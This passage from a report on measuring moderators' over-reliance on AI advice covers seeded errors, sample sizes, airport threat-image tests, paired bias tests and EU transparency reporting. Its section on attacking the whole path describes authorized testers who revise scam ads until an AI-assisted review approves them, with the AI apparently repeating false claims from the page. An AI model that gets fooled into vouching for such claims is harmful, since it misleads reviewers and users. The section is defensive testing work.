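5. Tell reviewers afterward which items were tests.

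The seeded errors should be of several kinds, as in the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues. A platform would want to include permitted posts wrongly flagged, correct verdicts supported by false facts, and, most importantly, violating posts wrongly cleared. The Snapchat experiment left out this last kind.

Reviewers must also have some way to catch each seeded error. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI's errors follow no pattern a person can recognize, the person can do no better than follow whichever is usually right, the AI or their own judgment. A high over-reliance rate on seeded errors that reviewers had no way to catch would be due to a lack of evidence on the screen, not to carelessness.

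The number of wrong-advice cases needed to estimate a rate p to within a margin d, at 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

The cautious choice for p is 50%, because it gives the largest n. For a margin of 5 percentage points,

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

Without seeding, a platform whose AI is wrong on 5% of violating items would need 385 / 0.05 = 7,700 reviewed violating items to collect 385 AI errors. If one item in ten is violating, experts would have to search 77,000 items to find those errors. With seeding, the platform needs 385 items with known answers.

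That number is a minimum because the formula assumes independent cases, and decisions by the same reviewer tend to resemble one another. If each reviewer judges ten seeds and the correlation between their decisions is 0.05, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 560. Showing everyone the same 20 posts would be worse, since the result would mostly describe those 20 posts. A platform that wants the same precision for each of ten languages needs ten times as many cases.

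### Artificial threats at airports

Many airports test their security staff in a similar way. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener raises an alarm, the system immediately reveals whether the threat was artificial.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who spotted more artificial threats also did better in the covert tests, so the artificial threats are a useful test. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the artificial ones. A platform should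 likewise expect its moderators to catch somewhat fewer real errors than seeded ones.

Part of the reason may be that some inserted images look wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 professional screeners on 600 images, about one in six of which had a visible flaw. For example, a bomb might lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, which made it easier to notice. The overall effect was small. The researchers estimate that the miss rate at the airport would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% without such misalignments. Moderators could similarly recognize a test from a seeded post that mentions last year's election, or from a note in a style the AI never uses.

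Familiarity with the test images is another problem. The airport's hit rate rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had come to recognize the images. As scores bunched near the top, telling good screeners from weaker ones took more images. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. Reaching that level took 93 images per screener in the first six months and 189 in the last six.

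A reliability of 0.7 is adequate for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual, and ideally more than 0.9. If a test has reliability r, making it k times as long gives a reliability of

k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

Raising a test's reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 requires making it about 3.9 times as long, so if 100 seeded errors gave a reliability of 0.7 for one reviewer, 0.9 would take about 390. At one seeded error per hundred posts, a reviewer who judges 1,600 posts a day would need about 24 working days to see that many. Seeded errors are therefore much better suited to judging an interface than to disciplining a reviewer over a handful of mistakes.

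The X-ray machines in the study had no automatic explosive detection, so the tests measured how well screeners spot threats but not whether they follow a machine's wrong advice. To test whether moderators do, a platform has to plant wrong AI advice along with the test violations.

### How tests change reviewers' behavior

Seeding makes errors more common, and people find common things more easily than rare ones. Airports insert artificial threats partly for this reason. In the earlier queue of 1,000 items, the AI wrongly cleared five. Seeding ten more wrong all-clears would triple that number, and reviewers who saw more mistakes would probably start to check more. This extra vigilance is a benefit if the platform seeds errors all year, but a single two-week test will underestimate how much reviewers over-rely on the AI during the rest of the year.

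Reviewers may also start to distrust the AI in general and reject its good advice. The platform can detect this because under-reliance will rise on the seeds where the advice is correct.

Less obviously, immediate feedback can lead reviewers to dismiss real problems. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet only artificial threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no artificial one. Similarly, a reviewer who doubts a note could drop the doubt on learning that the note isn't a test. It is safer to reveal the seeded tests at the end of a shift, after reviewers have closed their cases.

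Some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores. On a platform, a reviewer who expects a penalty for every missed seed has a reason to remove borderline posts or pass them to someone else. Telling reviewers that they will be tested, but not when, is fairer than keeping the tests secret and should do little harm to the results. The screeners in the study also knew they were being monitored.

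### Paired items

To look for bias, testers write two versions of a post that differ only in language, dialect, or the author's apparent group. The AI writes a note for each version as usual. Each reviewer sees only one version, chosen at random, because someone who saw both would notice the resemblance. The platform then compares the removal rates for the two versions.

A gap in removal rates could come from the AI or from the reviewers' own leanings, so other reviewers should judge both versions of each post without assistance. Suppose unaided reviewers remove 50% of posts in a standard dialect and 52% of the matching posts in a minority dialect, while assisted reviewers remove 50% and 58%. The AI has then widened the gap from 2 points to 8. A test needs about 2,200 decisions in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point increase.

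Translated pairs are hard to make because an insult may be mild in one language and severe in another. Native speakers should confirm that the two versions are equally offensive before anyone compares removal rates. If the AI misreads sarcasm equally badly in both versions, the comparison will not reveal the problem.

### Attacking the whole path

Seeded errors show what happens after the AI makes a mistake, but not whether an outsider can cause one. To test that, a platform needs authorized testers who attack the entire process, from submission to final decision.

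The platform first agrees on a goal with the testers, such as getting a fake shop approved, and gives them roughly what a real fraudster would have: new accounts, a modest budget and no inside information. The testers submit ads through the normal form, and each ad goes through the usual checks, queue, AI note and reviewer. A marker that neither the AI nor the reviewer can see stops the ad from running if the reviewer approves it. The testers learn only what an ordinary advertiser would learn, and may then revise the ad and try again. Letting them adapt is essential, as Nasr and colleagues showed.

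Afterward, the platform traces each successful attack back through the trust boundaries. For example, the AI may have repeated a false claim from the page, and the reviewer may have approved the ad without opening the source. The platform should also show the same ads to unaided reviewers, because approvals by assisted reviewers might only mean that the testers wrote convincing scams. If assisted reviewers approve 50 of 200 test ads and unaided reviewers approve 30, the assistance is making this attack easier.

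These approval rates describe one team's ads. A more skilled team might get twice as many through, so a platform can't use the rates to estimate how often real fraudsters succeed.

### When experts disagree

All of these tests except the paired comparison require knowing the right answer. For a suspected scam, later events may reveal it, since it is usually clear after a month whether the goods arrived. For hate speech, the platform can have several experts judge each item independently, without seeing the AI's note, and seed errors only on items where nearly all of them agree.

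Mistakes in this step distort the results. Suppose reviewers follow wrong advice 40% of the time and right advice 90% of the time. If the advice that experts judged wrong is actually right for one seed in ten, the measured over-reliance rate would be 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 90% = 45% instead of 40%.

Tests that use only clear cases leave out borderline posts, where the AI's advice may well have the most influence. A platform can measure that influence without deciding which answer is right. It can take posts that experts disagree on and randomly show half the reviewers "violates" and the other half "permitted" as the AI's advice. Both groups see the same posts, and only the advice differs. If 70% of the first group remove the posts and 40% of the second do, the difference in advice changed the removal rate by 30 percentage points.

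### When to test again

A new model makes different mistakes, so the platform needs new seeds based on them. It also needs a new comparison with unaided review, even if the new model is more accurate, because more reviewers may miss errors that are rarer or better written. After a rule changes, experts have to recheck the answers to old test items, since some posts that broke the old rule may now be permitted. A newly discovered attack requires another round of adversarial testing and new seeds that imitate the notes the attack produces.

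Both the tool and the reviewers can change without an announcement. Help Net Security reports that toxicity scores from the same commercial service have varied significantly over time. In the DeepMind experiments, the benefit of quoted evidence disappeared as people gained practice. Having reviewers judge a small random sample of items without AI assistance throughout the year would reveal both kinds of drift sooner than an annual test.

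### What platforms have to publish

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish regular reports on moderation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a common template for these reports, which the largest platforms first had to use for the second half of 2025. The template requires platforms to report the accuracy, precision and recall of automated systems. For human reviewers, it covers their number, languages, qualifications, training and support. Platforms "may also provide" information on the reviewers' accuracy.

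*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first of these reports from eight platforms. The table gives some of the figures the platforms reported for their automated systems.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
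| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Because most content breaks no rule, Facebook could report 100% accuracy (presumably rounded) with a recall of only 52%. YouTube's recall of 0.15% for user content is so low that it probably reflects an unusual way of counting. The platforms choose and explain their own methods, so the figures are a poor basis for ranking them. The template requires platforms to cover all 24 official EU languages, but only Facebook and Instagram did.

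None of these numbers describes a reviewer working with an AI. The template counts measures taken solely by automated means and those taken without them, and an assisted reviewer's decision doesn't clearly belong to either group. The EU's separate database of individual moderation decisions has a category for partly automated ones, but Trujillo and colleagues found that platforms use it inconsistently. Pinterest put 99% of its decisions there, while its own report described very high levels of full automation. X marked nearly all its decisions as involving no automation, though it apparently made them almost instantly.

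The European Commission is optimistic in saying that the common format makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms, since even a single platform's figures may not match. YouTube's report listed about 30 million actions it had taken on its own initiative against user content under its terms, while the database contained 170,000.

Platforms must also report how many decisions they reversed after complaints. This figure comes closer to measuring final decisions, but it mainly captures wrongful removals, because a fraudster whose fake shop is approved has no reason to complain.

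The largest platforms also have to undergo independent audits, though KPMG (2026) notes that two of them, Temu and the pornography site XNXX.com, had not published an audit report by December 2025. An auditor could confirm every number in the reporting template without learning anything about over-reliance, because the template doesn't cover it.

Platforms could fill much of the gap by publishing a few more figures: the share of decisions that reviewers made with AI assistance, their miss rates with and without it on randomly chosen items, and their over-reliance rate on seeded errors, with the number of cases and a breakdown by language. Adversaries could use an over-reliance rate to estimate roughly how often fooling the AI would also fool the reviewer, but they wouldn't learn from it how to fool the AI.
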